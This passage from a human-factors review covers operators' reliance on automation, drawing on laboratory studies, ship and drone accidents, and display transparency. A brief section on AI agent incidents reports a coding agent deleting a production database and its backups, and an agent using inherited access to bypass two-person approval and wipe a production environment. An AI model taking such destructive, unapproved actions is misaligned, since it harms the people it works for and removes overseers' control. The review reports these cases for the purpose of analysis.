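More automation tended to go with better routine performance, but with worse performance after the automation failed. The researchers compare this to felling trees, where the tallest trees fall the farthest. The workload results were less consistent. Six experiments found lower workload with more automation, but two found the opposite.

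The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the harm to performance after a breakdown is less certain than the averages suggest. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. The return-to-manual result had a p-value of 0.031, which an ordinary two-tailed test would double to 0.062, just above the usual threshold. Two of the nine values, −0.33 and +0.33, came from separate reports by Lorenz and colleagues and cancelled each other out.

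Ranks also discard the size of an effect. The −0.82 for AutoCAMS is close to the maximum, although Manzey and colleagues considered the effect weak. The same experiment's value for situation awareness is −0.71, and following a wrong diagnosis was counted as lost awareness. The formula gives exactly this value if unaided students did better than those with an assistant and the three assistants tied. In that case, the value would reflect the difference between having an assistant and having none, and could not show that a more automated assistant is worse. Li and colleagues' experiment is also among the 18, so the meta-analysis does not independently confirm either study.

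Most of the participants were students, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency also occurs in experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

The meta-analysis is best known for concluding that the danger rises when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments compared the two kinds of system, and their average tau for return-to-manual performance was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from the same Berlin team. One was the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment, in which students with the advisory assistant improved at manual control just as those with the diagnosis-only assistant did. Only the group whose assistant carried out the actions got worse. On that evidence, operators who may have to take over by hand are at greater risk with an assistant that acts than with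 one that only recommends what to do.

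## Do trained and tired crews behave like the people in laboratory studies?

Most of the evidence on failing assistants comes from students who learned a simplified task in a few hours and then worked alone. Licensed plant operators and astronauts should have some advantages. They know how their equipment behaves when something is wrong, they follow procedures that may require them to take a reading before acting, and they have more reason to be careful because their mistakes can injure a colleague.

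Operators also work in teams. In the AutoCAMS experiment, participants who checked the assistant's wrong diagnosis completely caught the error at most 69% of the time. If two crew members each had a 69% chance of catching it and checked independently, both would miss it about one time in ten. Real checks are seldom independent, because both people have usually read the assistant's diagnosis before they look at the readings, and each may assume that the other is checking carefully.

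Experience can also make over-reliance worse. The AutoCAMS students saw at most 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. A professional may have seen thousands, and may not have done the job by hand since training. The student results could therefore overstate or understate the danger. Expertise doesn't give complete protection, since pilots followed wrong advice about ice on their aircraft.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

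In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) investigated whether the trade-off found in the meta-analysis, known as the *lumberjack effect*, holds in a real control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a critical reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a computerised procedure system helped crews test the equipment that relieves excess pressure in the plant. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of help, with eight crews in each condition. When a valve failed to close, the researchers measured how well the crews dealt with it. They also measured workload and situation awareness, and asked the operators whether the automation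 had left them out of touch with the process.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or how crews handled the valve. Situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

### The exchange with Kaber

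Jamieson and Skraaning had already made a broader case in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a response to the human-factors researcher David Kaber. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation often disagree, but he wanted to refine the models, partly because designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not much use to a designer, and that after 65 years the fault probably lay in the concepts. They cited several airlines that had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale.

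They also objected that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. For routine performance, the four values of Kendall's tau were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average close to zero, compared with +0.51 for all the experiments that measured it. This small sample casts doubt on whether more automation improves even routine performance.

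Only one of the four has a value for performance after the automation failed. That value is 0, from an experiment with air traffic controllers. This is very little evidence either way, and the 0 may only reflect a small sample. Experiments with professionals tend to be small because professionals are scarce, and small experiments often produce ties even when a real difference exists.

### Did the nuclear experiment test the right failure?

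Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself stops or makes an error, such as suggesting a wrong step. An assistant that helps with faults and keeps working might well improve the response to a stuck valve.

This is a strong objection, and the earlier paper by Jamieson and Skraaning seems to support it. Its table of results includes one of their own experiments, unpublished at the time, with licensed operators and four levels of procedure automation, which is probably the same experiment. The table lists its performance result under routine work and has no entry for performance after a failure.

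The result is still somewhat relevant because Bainbridge's concern about people losing track of a process applies to broken equipment as well as broken software. If crews had stopped following the plant because the software was running the procedure, we would expect them to deal with the valve more slowly. They showed no sign of this, but the experiment did not test whether they would have followed a wrong instruction.

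The two sides also disagree about how to measure situation awareness. The nuclear experiment tested whether operators knew which readings were important in the current state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the test partly measures general knowledge of the plant. But general knowledge can't easily explain the whole result, because the same crews worked with different degrees of automation and presumably knew the plant equally well each time. The more automated versions may have drawn operators' attention to the important readings, which is useful but doesn't show that they knew the values.

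The operators' own ratings, however, fitted the lumberjack effect. Operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues think they deserved more, since the rating questions came closest to measuring the effect in dispute.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance. An ordinary two-tailed test comparing eight crews under two conditions would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detection, the difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Finding no effect on performance is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Low power is a much less convincing explanation for the rise in situation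 awareness, which the earlier paper describes as a large effect (a partial eta-squared of 0.30).

The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators, and say it is still an open question whether the effect extends to real workplaces. That seems right. The nuclear experiment is a good reason not to assume that a control room will show the same effects as a student laboratory, but it gives little reason to expect crews to cope when their assistant fails.

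### Astronauts and students docking a spacecraft

*Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness in Manual and Automation-Aided Rendezvous and Docking* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2019) compared experts and beginners on the same task. The 12 experts were four astronauts, five reserve astronauts and three astronaut trainers, each with at least 300 class hours of manual docking. The 15 beginners were science and engineering graduate students.

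Each person flew six simulated dockings of a Shenzhou spacecraft with the Tiangong space laboratory, starting 120 metres away. In manual runs, they used one handle to control the spacecraft's position and another to control its orientation. In aided runs, the automation controlled orientation and the person controlled position. The accuracy score combined errors in position, angle and speed at the moment of docking, and the efficiency score combined time and fuel.

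| Measure | Students, manual | Students, aided | Experts, manual | Experts, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Efficiency (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 58.5 | 79.5 | 94.5 | 93.9 |

The automation made the students much more accurate and lowered their workload. The experts became more efficient, but their accuracy, workload and overall situation awareness did not change significantly. They had little room to become more accurate, since they already scored 0.97 by hand.

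Du and colleagues' results don't really support their conclusion that automation can be detrimental to highly experienced operators. The fall in accuracy from 0.97 to 0.93 could easily be chance, and the experts' small declines in understanding and spare attention did not reach even the usual threshold for significance, let alone the researchers' stricter one. The experts had also never used the aided mode before, so unfamiliarity could explain a slight decline. The researchers appear to have treated repeated runs by the same person as independent, which would make all the results look more certain than a sample of 27 people justifies.

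The students' 21-point gain in situation awareness is also less impressive than it looks, because the questionnaire, the same one used for Daphne-AT, gives a higher total when a task becomes less demanding. About 12 of the points came from lower demand, five from more available attention and only four from better understanding.

The automation never failed in this study, but the manual scores suggest how each group would perform if it did. A student's accuracy would fall from about 0.88 to something like 0.58, while an expert's would still be about 0.97. But the experts' skill came from hundreds of hours of manual practice, and the study doesn't show how well they would dock by hand after several years of using the automation.

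### Holding a vessel in position after an interruption

Real operators often have to leave a display and come back to it. On offshore vessels with dynamic positioning, a computer runs the propellers and thrusters to keep the vessel in place while it drills or lays pipe, and an operator watches for signs that the vessel is about to drift. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested an assistant for this job. The 22 participants were students new to the work, because experienced operators were hard to recruit. Two experienced operators helped make the scenarios realistic.

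Participants watched nine readings, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When an alarm sounded, they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In half the scenarios, they spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. The assistant put an arrow beside any reading that had changed significantly, but participants had to decide what the change meant.

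After an interruption, people chose the right response 58% of the time without the arrows and 78% with them. Their average response time fell from 26.4 to 23.9 seconds with the arrows, but people who watched continuously without them took about 14.6 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues think the arrows showed people what had changed but didn't help them remember what they had been doing.

When nobody interrupted them, participants were right 80% of the time without the arrows and 70% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. An experiment without interruptions would therefore have found no benefit, which is a reason to reproduce the interruptions of real work even when the participants are students. The results don't show how much the arrows would help experienced operators, who told the researchers that they already look for changes in key readings.

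### When to step in

Expertise also affects how long people wait before they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied 27 people supervising a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. The study came from CSIRO, whose robots took part in the cave searches described earlier. The researchers classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced. The experienced participants had used the simulator for one to five years.

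Each person watched four runs and could intervene once in each, by giving the robot a new destination. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would have covered.

Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Intermediate and experienced participants waited until the robot was closer to being really stuck, because they knew that it sometimes freed itself. The robot covered more ground after their interventions than it did alone, but not significantly more after novices' interventions.

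A late intervention is therefore not necessarily a sign of complacency, and someone who steps in quickly may just not know what the robot can do. However, people in the experiment had a reason to wait, because they could intervene only once. On a real mission, an operator who redirects a robot too soon can usually redirect it again.

Experience helped less when nothing looked wrong. In one tunnel, the robot kept moving but took a long route it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot did better alone than after people intervened.

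Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediate participants 4.2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices overestimate themselves, while intermediate users know more about what they might be missing. These differences need confirmation because only five participants were experienced and the analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as independent. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. This is sensible when the robot is stuck, but it wouldn't have helped in the tunnel where the robot did not detect its mistake.

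### Checking more carefully when tired

In an AutoCAMS experiment, 32 engineering students relied less on an assistant when they were tired, even though checking it takes effort. Half had the diagnosis-only assistant and half had the full one. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first.

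Near the end of the second session, the assistant gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. Tired students also opened more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis (97%, compared with 92% during the day) and spent longer on the check (22.7 seconds, compared with 19.6).

On that fault, the daytime students who followed the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed, while those who rejected the diagnosis opened all of them. In the 2012 experiment, by contrast, most of the misled students had opened every reading. More careful checking at night would help with skipped readings, but it might do less for people who look at a reading without taking it in.

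This is probably because the students knew they were tired and made an extra effort to avoid mistakes. But they rated the work as more effortful at night and were slower to confirm the spacecraft's communication link. After losing the assistant, students who had used the full version were also slower to diagnose faults at night than during the day, and had more trouble controlling the oxygen by hand, although the statistical evidence for these differences was borderline.

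This is encouraging for a single night shift, but we should be careful about applying it to a crew in the fourth month of a mission. The students were only moderately impaired, with average reaction times of 309 milliseconds at night and 293 during the day. They also had few other demands on their attention. A crew that is short of sleep for weeks may stop noticing how tired it is, or may be unable to spare the effort for extra checks.

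### Why the studies disagree

The results may differ more because of what went wrong than because of the crews' expertise. In the nuclear simulator, the equipment failed but the assistant kept working, and in the docking and vessel studies the assistant also worked throughout. CSIRO's robot usually got stuck where people could see it. The AutoCAMS assistants gave plausible but wrong advice, which is much harder to notice. A crew could handle a stuck valve well when the assistant is working and still follow its advice when it is wrong, so the nuclear and AutoCAMS results can both be correct.

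The studies also used "situation awareness" to mean different things. Nuclear operators showed that they knew which readings were important, the docking and vessel participants rated their own awareness, and the meta-analysis counted following a wrong diagnosis as a loss of awareness. More automation could easily improve one of these measures and harm another.

Expertise probably explains some of the disagreement, but how people acquired it matters. The astronauts had trained by hand, so they could do the task without the automation and gained little accuracy from it. People who learn with an assistant from the start may become equally experienced without acquiring that manual skill. To test the effect of manual practice, researchers could give the same plant fault to crews with and without recent practice, have the procedure system leave out a necessary step, and ask the operators whether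 the valve is open.

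## What do accidents show about assistance that failed its operators?

Accidents, unlike these experiments, involve unplanned faults, often in equipment that a crew has used for years. One of the best-documented cases of trained people following a faulty assistant happened on a cruise ship. Its officers were on board but supervised the steering through displays, much as a remote operator does.

### The Royal Majesty

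The Royal Majesty left Bermuda at noon on 9 June 1995, bound for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

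The autopilot kept the ship on a preset track by using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna started to separate at its connector. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for drift from wind and current, and an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot for the rest of the voyage.

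The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and marking its position data as invalid. It also showed SOL and DR, for "solution" and "dead reckoning", on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. It could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The autopilot did not check whether the positions it received were marked invalid. Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, had assumed that any equipment using the positions would check for the marking. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank positions or stop sending them.

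The autopilot also calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning, and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same compass and speed measurements, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The chance that this check would find the error, q in the earlier formula, was practically zero.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied it from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the error. The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land, and it was correct when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they would by then have been about 14 miles apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody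 had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

### What the officers could see

At about 18:45 the chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A radar target appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance, but it was probably another buoy, some 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. He did not tell the master this, although the master had asked several times whether he had seen the buoy.

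The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket's radio towers, which are not normally visible from the traffic lanes about 30 miles away. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly before the grounding, he also took no action when a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead.

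Other equipment could have warned him. The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have given him as much as 40 minutes' notice. His radar was on its 6-mile range, but the 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket.

The officers knew what SOL and DR meant, and they must have looked at the receiver's screen about 30 times to copy positions from it. None of them remembered seeing the letters before the grounding. This resembles the behaviour of the AutoCAMS students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

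The officers also expected GPS trouble to be obvious, because earlier interruptions had made the map jump and had usually set off the loud position alarm. They had come to rely on that alarm instead of the letters. Four months before the accident, the cruise line had moved the antenna to reduce these interruptions, and the crew complained much less afterwards. The antenna cable lay exposed on the bridge roof, where someone could trip over it, but the NTSB could not establish what had damaged it.

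### Was this over-reliance?

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" on the automated features of the bridge, poor training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

The case against the second officer is strong because he had a missing buoy and unexpected lights to weigh against the map. The chief officer had less reason for doubt, since the radar seemed to confirm the GPS, but he could easily have checked the GPS position against the Loran receiver. If each hourly comparison took one minute and an officer's time cost $100 an hour, checking throughout the 41-hour crossing would cost about $70. That would be worthwhile if it prevented one $7 million grounding in 100,000 crossings.

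The officers could not have known from experience that silent GPS failures were so rare. The ship had been in service for three years. Even if it had made two crossings a week, about 300 in all, without such a failure, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 100 crossings.

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that the NTSB focused on automation and almost ignored basic seamanship. This is partly unfair, because the NTSB also found that the two officers could have avoided the grounding by following long-standing watchkeeping practice, such as identifying buoys by eye. But the objection is a useful reminder that the crew could have discovered the error without special knowledge of the software.

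Their training had not prepared them for a malfunction. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job instruction and no examination. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought any, and no international rule required it to. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

STN Atlas later changed how its systems read position data and took steps to prevent their use with receivers that could switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB recommended formal training, automatic comparison of independent receivers, and alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also wanted manufacturers to conduct failure modes and effects analyses, which examine how each part could fail and what would happen next. It thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the faults in this system.

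### A lever with two jobs at Nogales

The crash of a remotely piloted aircraft in Arizona had a different cause. At about 03:50 on 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed while on border patrol, about 10 nautical miles north-west of Nogales airport and within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. A pilot from the aircraft's manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield.

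The station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, which reproduces the NTSB's account, one lever worked differently on each. On the pilot's console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera operator's console, the lever controlled the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle. If the pilot transferred control of the aircraft to the camera operator's console, its lever became the fuel control.

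During the flight, the pilot's console froze and he switched to the other one. The checklist required him to match the levers first and to have a pilot in each seat. He did neither, and later said he had been in a "hurry". The second console's lever was in the middle position, so switching to it cut off the fuel. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. An avionics technician in the station recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too.

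They deliberately cut the radio link. When the aircraft lost contact, its software was supposed to make it climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until contact returned. This would have been a sensible fallback if the consoles had been the only problem, but the aircraft could not climb with its engine off. It had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and its automatic ignition could not work without that link. Shortly after the technician cut the radio link, an instructor came in and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft was too low for the station to regain contact.

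The record does not support calling this over-reliance, because the pilot was not following an assistant's advice or trusting it to fly correctly. He made an error while transferring control, and because of the lever's design, that error caused an engine failure. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his failure to use the checklist and his instructor's absence. Customs had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in another building.

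The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training record listed handover procedures among the items he had not completed. The consoles had also locked up nine times in three months, including twice before take-off that day, and nobody had found the cause.

Air traffic controllers expected too much of an unmanned aircraft's automation, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007). The aircraft had flown back to its base after earlier losses of contact, so they assumed it would do so again. But Customs had changed the programmed route without telling them. A supervisor waited about 45 minutes to hear that the aircraft had landed, and then did not know what to do. The controllers had some reason for their assumption at first. But FAA procedures required them to treat an unexpected loss of radar and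 radio contact as an emergency, and they did not apply those procedures to an unmanned aircraft.

The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* lists 17 recommendations to Customs and five to the FAA. The NTSB wanted Customs to have the controls modified to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, add clear warnings for a stopped engine or a frozen console, provide a way to restart the engine after losing contact, and have a backup pilot readily available. The list does not show how much Customs went on to change.

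### When taking over goes wrong

Operators can also get into trouble by switching automation off. On 18 July 2006, the cruise ship Crown Princess heeled to about 24 degrees off Florida, and 298 passengers and crew were injured. The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) describes how the senior officer on watch had disengaged the automatic steering and taken the wheel to counteract what he perceived as a high rate of turn. He did not simply accept what the automation was doing, but to keep a ship steady, an operator who takes over must also know how much to steer and in which direction.

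The operator of an offshore vessel may have very little time to take over from the computer that holds its position. Van der Kleij and colleagues point out that if a large platform drives off its position towards another one, its operator often won't have the extra time to work out what is happening. They based the scenarios in their simulation on an industry record of incidents from 1994 to 2003. Some scenarios included a reading that stopped changing because of a faulty sensor or display.

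An attentive operator might notice that a number has frozen, but the Royal Majesty's false position was harder to detect because it kept moving along the planned track at a believable speed.

### Incidents with recent AI agents

For newer systems, public evidence comes mostly from collections of incidents rather than full investigations. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures between people and AI agents, which they define as systems that act towards a user's goals with some autonomy. They began with 3,754 records from two public repositories, as of 17 June 2026, and searched them for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates and cases that did not fit their definition, they sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure.

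Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that proportion holds for all the records passed over, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the eligible total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

Very few of the incidents in this collection involve an operator who has stopped supervising. Wang and colleagues classed 54 incidents as unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. In 49 of these the agent had little autonomy, and most often people had come to depend on a chatbot as a confidant or adviser. The other five involved more autonomous agents. Five is only a rough estimate of the cases where people relied on an agent's judgement, because the researchers do not count these separately and some of the 49 may be among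 them.

Wang and colleagues cite a fatal 2016 crash as an example of lapsed supervision. A Tesla driver had Autopilot engaged for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system regularly for months, and Wang and colleagues attribute his behaviour to a habit formed while Autopilot worked as expected.

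Other categories are more relevant to remote operators. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous agents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Closer supervision would hardly have helped unless the agent had needed permission to start.

In another 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the agent or hand the problem to a person. An Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

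A requirement for human approval can also fail. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned a bug to Kiro, a coding agent, which inherited the engineer's elevated access. Production changes normally needed sign-off from two people, but this access let Kiro bypass the requirement. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. At Nogales, too, a rule required a second person but was not applied when it was needed. Neither case shows that someone trusted an assistant against the evidence.

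The collection is limited as evidence for hazardous work because it consists mainly of software incidents, and the repositories draw on press reports, which favour severe outcomes and consumer products. The repositories also do not record how many actions an agent took after a person's last input, or whether an approval step existed. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against treating their counts as estimates of how common each failure is.

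### What accident records leave out

Accident reports rarely show how often people behaved the same way without harm. The NTSB's report on the Royal Majesty quotes a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. If, for illustration, 10% of officers on safe voyages had the same gaps in knowledge, an officer with those gaps would be nearly five times as likely to have an accident as one without them. If the proportion on safe voyages were also 35%, both officers would be equally likely to have an accident, and the only evidence that the gaps mattered would be the investigators' judgement.

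Accident reports also leave out the accidents that assistance prevented. Suppose ships run aground 20 times in 10,000 crossings without an automated navigation system and five times with one. If over-reliance contributes to four of those five groundings, it will appear in 80% of the reports, even though the system prevented 15 groundings. *On Your Watch*, a later analysis of the Royal Majesty grounding, considers automation's part in successful navigation as well as in failure.

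Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. A reader learns of the missing buoy, the red lights and the discoloured water within a few paragraphs, already knowing how the voyage ended. The second officer encountered them over about two hours, while a detailed map showed the ship on course. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had stood watch alone for only three weeks, so he had limited experience of what was normal on that route.

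One way to reduce this bias is to ask whether a sign would have seemed strange to someone who did not know the outcome. The red lights would have seemed strange, because officers do not normally see them from the traffic lanes. The chief officer's radar target would not, since it appeared where he expected a buoy. The NTSB similarly considered it reasonable that the second officer had not responded to a radio call at about 20:42, in which a fishing boat tried to contact a cruise ship that was in an unusual place. The English part of the call conveyed no urgency, and the fishing crews discussed the ship's wrong position only in Portuguese.

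Investigators also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The chief officer's account of checking the Loran receiver does not fit the ship's position. At Nogales, nobody had recorded the pilot's telephone calls or the conversations inside the ground station, which hampered the investigation. The NTSB asked for such recordings in future. They would help establish what an operator knew and said, but would not show whether the operator had looked at a warning without noticing it.

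## What should the assistant show to keep the operator informed?

A display can contain the right information and still leave the operator uninformed. The warning the Royal Majesty's officers needed was on a small screen, but none of them remembered seeing it.

To judge the assistant's advice, an operator needs to know the equipment's current state, the assistant's goal, the evidence for its conclusion and how likely that conclusion is to be right. They also need to know which situations the assistant handles badly, what it will do next and how old its data are. Most of this is long-standing design advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes earlier proposals that automation should display its purpose, its past performance and the range of conditions it was built for. The age of the data matters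 more when the operator is remote, because an old reading can look exactly like a new one.

Suppose the oxygen in a spacecraft cabin is falling. A poor message might read:

> Oxygen fault: supply valve blocked. Replace valve. Confidence: high.

A better message about the same fault might read:

An assistant monitoring a cabin's oxygen supply could show the operator this message: "Cabin oxygen is 19.6 kPa, below the target of 21 kPa, and falling by 0.3 kPa an hour. The probable cause is a blocked supply valve (70%), but a weak tank regulator is possible (25%). Flow through the valve is 40% below the commanded rate, which supports a blockage. Pressure upstream of the valve has not risen, which counts against one, but that reading is 12 minutes old. All other readings are under 10 seconds old. This software cannot detect leaks from the cabin. The backup supply will open at 19.0 kPa unless you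 cancel it. I suggest taking a new upstream pressure reading, which takes 1 minute."

Both messages give the same diagnosis. With the first, the crew can only accept it or investigate from scratch. The second shows them that the evidence against a blockage is also the oldest reading, that a minute's work might save them from dismantling a good valve, and that they have about two hours before the software acts. In the earlier formula for a worthwhile check, the second message lowers c, the work of checking, and raises q, the chance that a check finds an error.

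The second message is also much longer. An operator dealing with three alarms at once may read only its first line, so the designer still has to decide what to put there.

### Three levels of transparency

*Transparency* here means showing the operator what the assistant is doing, why, how sure it is and what it will do next. Teleoperation engineers often use the word to mean nearly the opposite, a link so good that the operator forgets the equipment is there. The best-known framework for showing operators this information is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at a US defence laboratory published in 2014.

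*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023) explains the model's three levels. Level 1 covers the assistant's goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind its advice. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen if the operator follows the advice, and how uncertain that is. The levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and foreseeing, the three parts of situation awareness. For example, van de Merwe and colleagues' review includes an interface for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. It displayed the robot's current resources at level 1, its priorities in following the squad at level 2, and the likely effect on its later resources at level 3.

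This is a useful checklist, but the evidence that each level helps is uneven. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency, more than half of them military. More transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an assistant's proposals or supervised it, though results varied with the task and the display.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, are more sceptical of Chen's model. They examined the experiments meant to validate it and found that designers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels, sometimes within one interface. A result for "level 2" in one experiment may therefore not be comparable with one for level 2 in another. Performance and trust sometimes improved as the model predicts, but the effects on situation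 awareness, which the model is named after, were small or absent.

### Changing only the display

To isolate the display's effect, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, gave 25 people the same shared-control software throughout and varied only what it revealed. Participants steered a robotic arm with a game controller. The software used their stick movements and the view from a camera on the arm to estimate which object they wanted, then blended its command with theirs using the formula given earlier.

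Each person tried six conditions. Two gave no feedback, namely manual control and assistance that did not show its estimate of the target. In the simpler visual display, a tablet showed a box around the object the software took to be the target. The fuller display put a labelled box around every candidate, with a confidence score and a colour from red to green. The simpler audio version spoke the name of the new object whenever the estimate changed, while the fuller one read out every candidate above 40% confidence, with its percentage.

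Participants did two tasks. In one, they put drinks and mustard bottles on separate shelves. In the other, they picked three items out of a cluttered group of six and put each in the right recycling bin.

With any of the four kinds of feedback, the software's estimate matched the intended object more of the time than without feedback, and changed less often. The four kinds did not differ significantly from one another. Since the software was the same in every condition, the improvement must have come from the participants. Someone who sees a box around the wrong bottle can push the stick more clearly towards the intended one. The operator at the two valves, whose detour around a pipe misled the software, would have seen the box on the right-hand valve and might not have mistaken the arm's drift for lag.

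People's preferences depended on the task:

| Condition | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| One box | 24% | 48% |
| All boxes, with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken name | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken confidence figures | 0% | 8% |

One participant liked the confidence numbers in the shelving task but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Spoken numbers were unpopular in both tasks, probably because a listener can't skip them the way a viewer can skip displayed ones.

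Showing more information did not always increase trust. In the sorting task, the single box raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, the only statistically significant increase in either task. Belsare and colleagues conclude that trust depends on information that suits the task rather than on full disclosure. That is plausible, but the trust analysis compared each display only with no feedback, and a study of 25 people could easily miss a moderate gain. Participants' preferences are better evidence for matching the display to the task.

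Participants also worked beside the arm and could look at it directly. A remote operator has only the screen, where six labelled boxes may cover part of the scene.

### Summarising the scene

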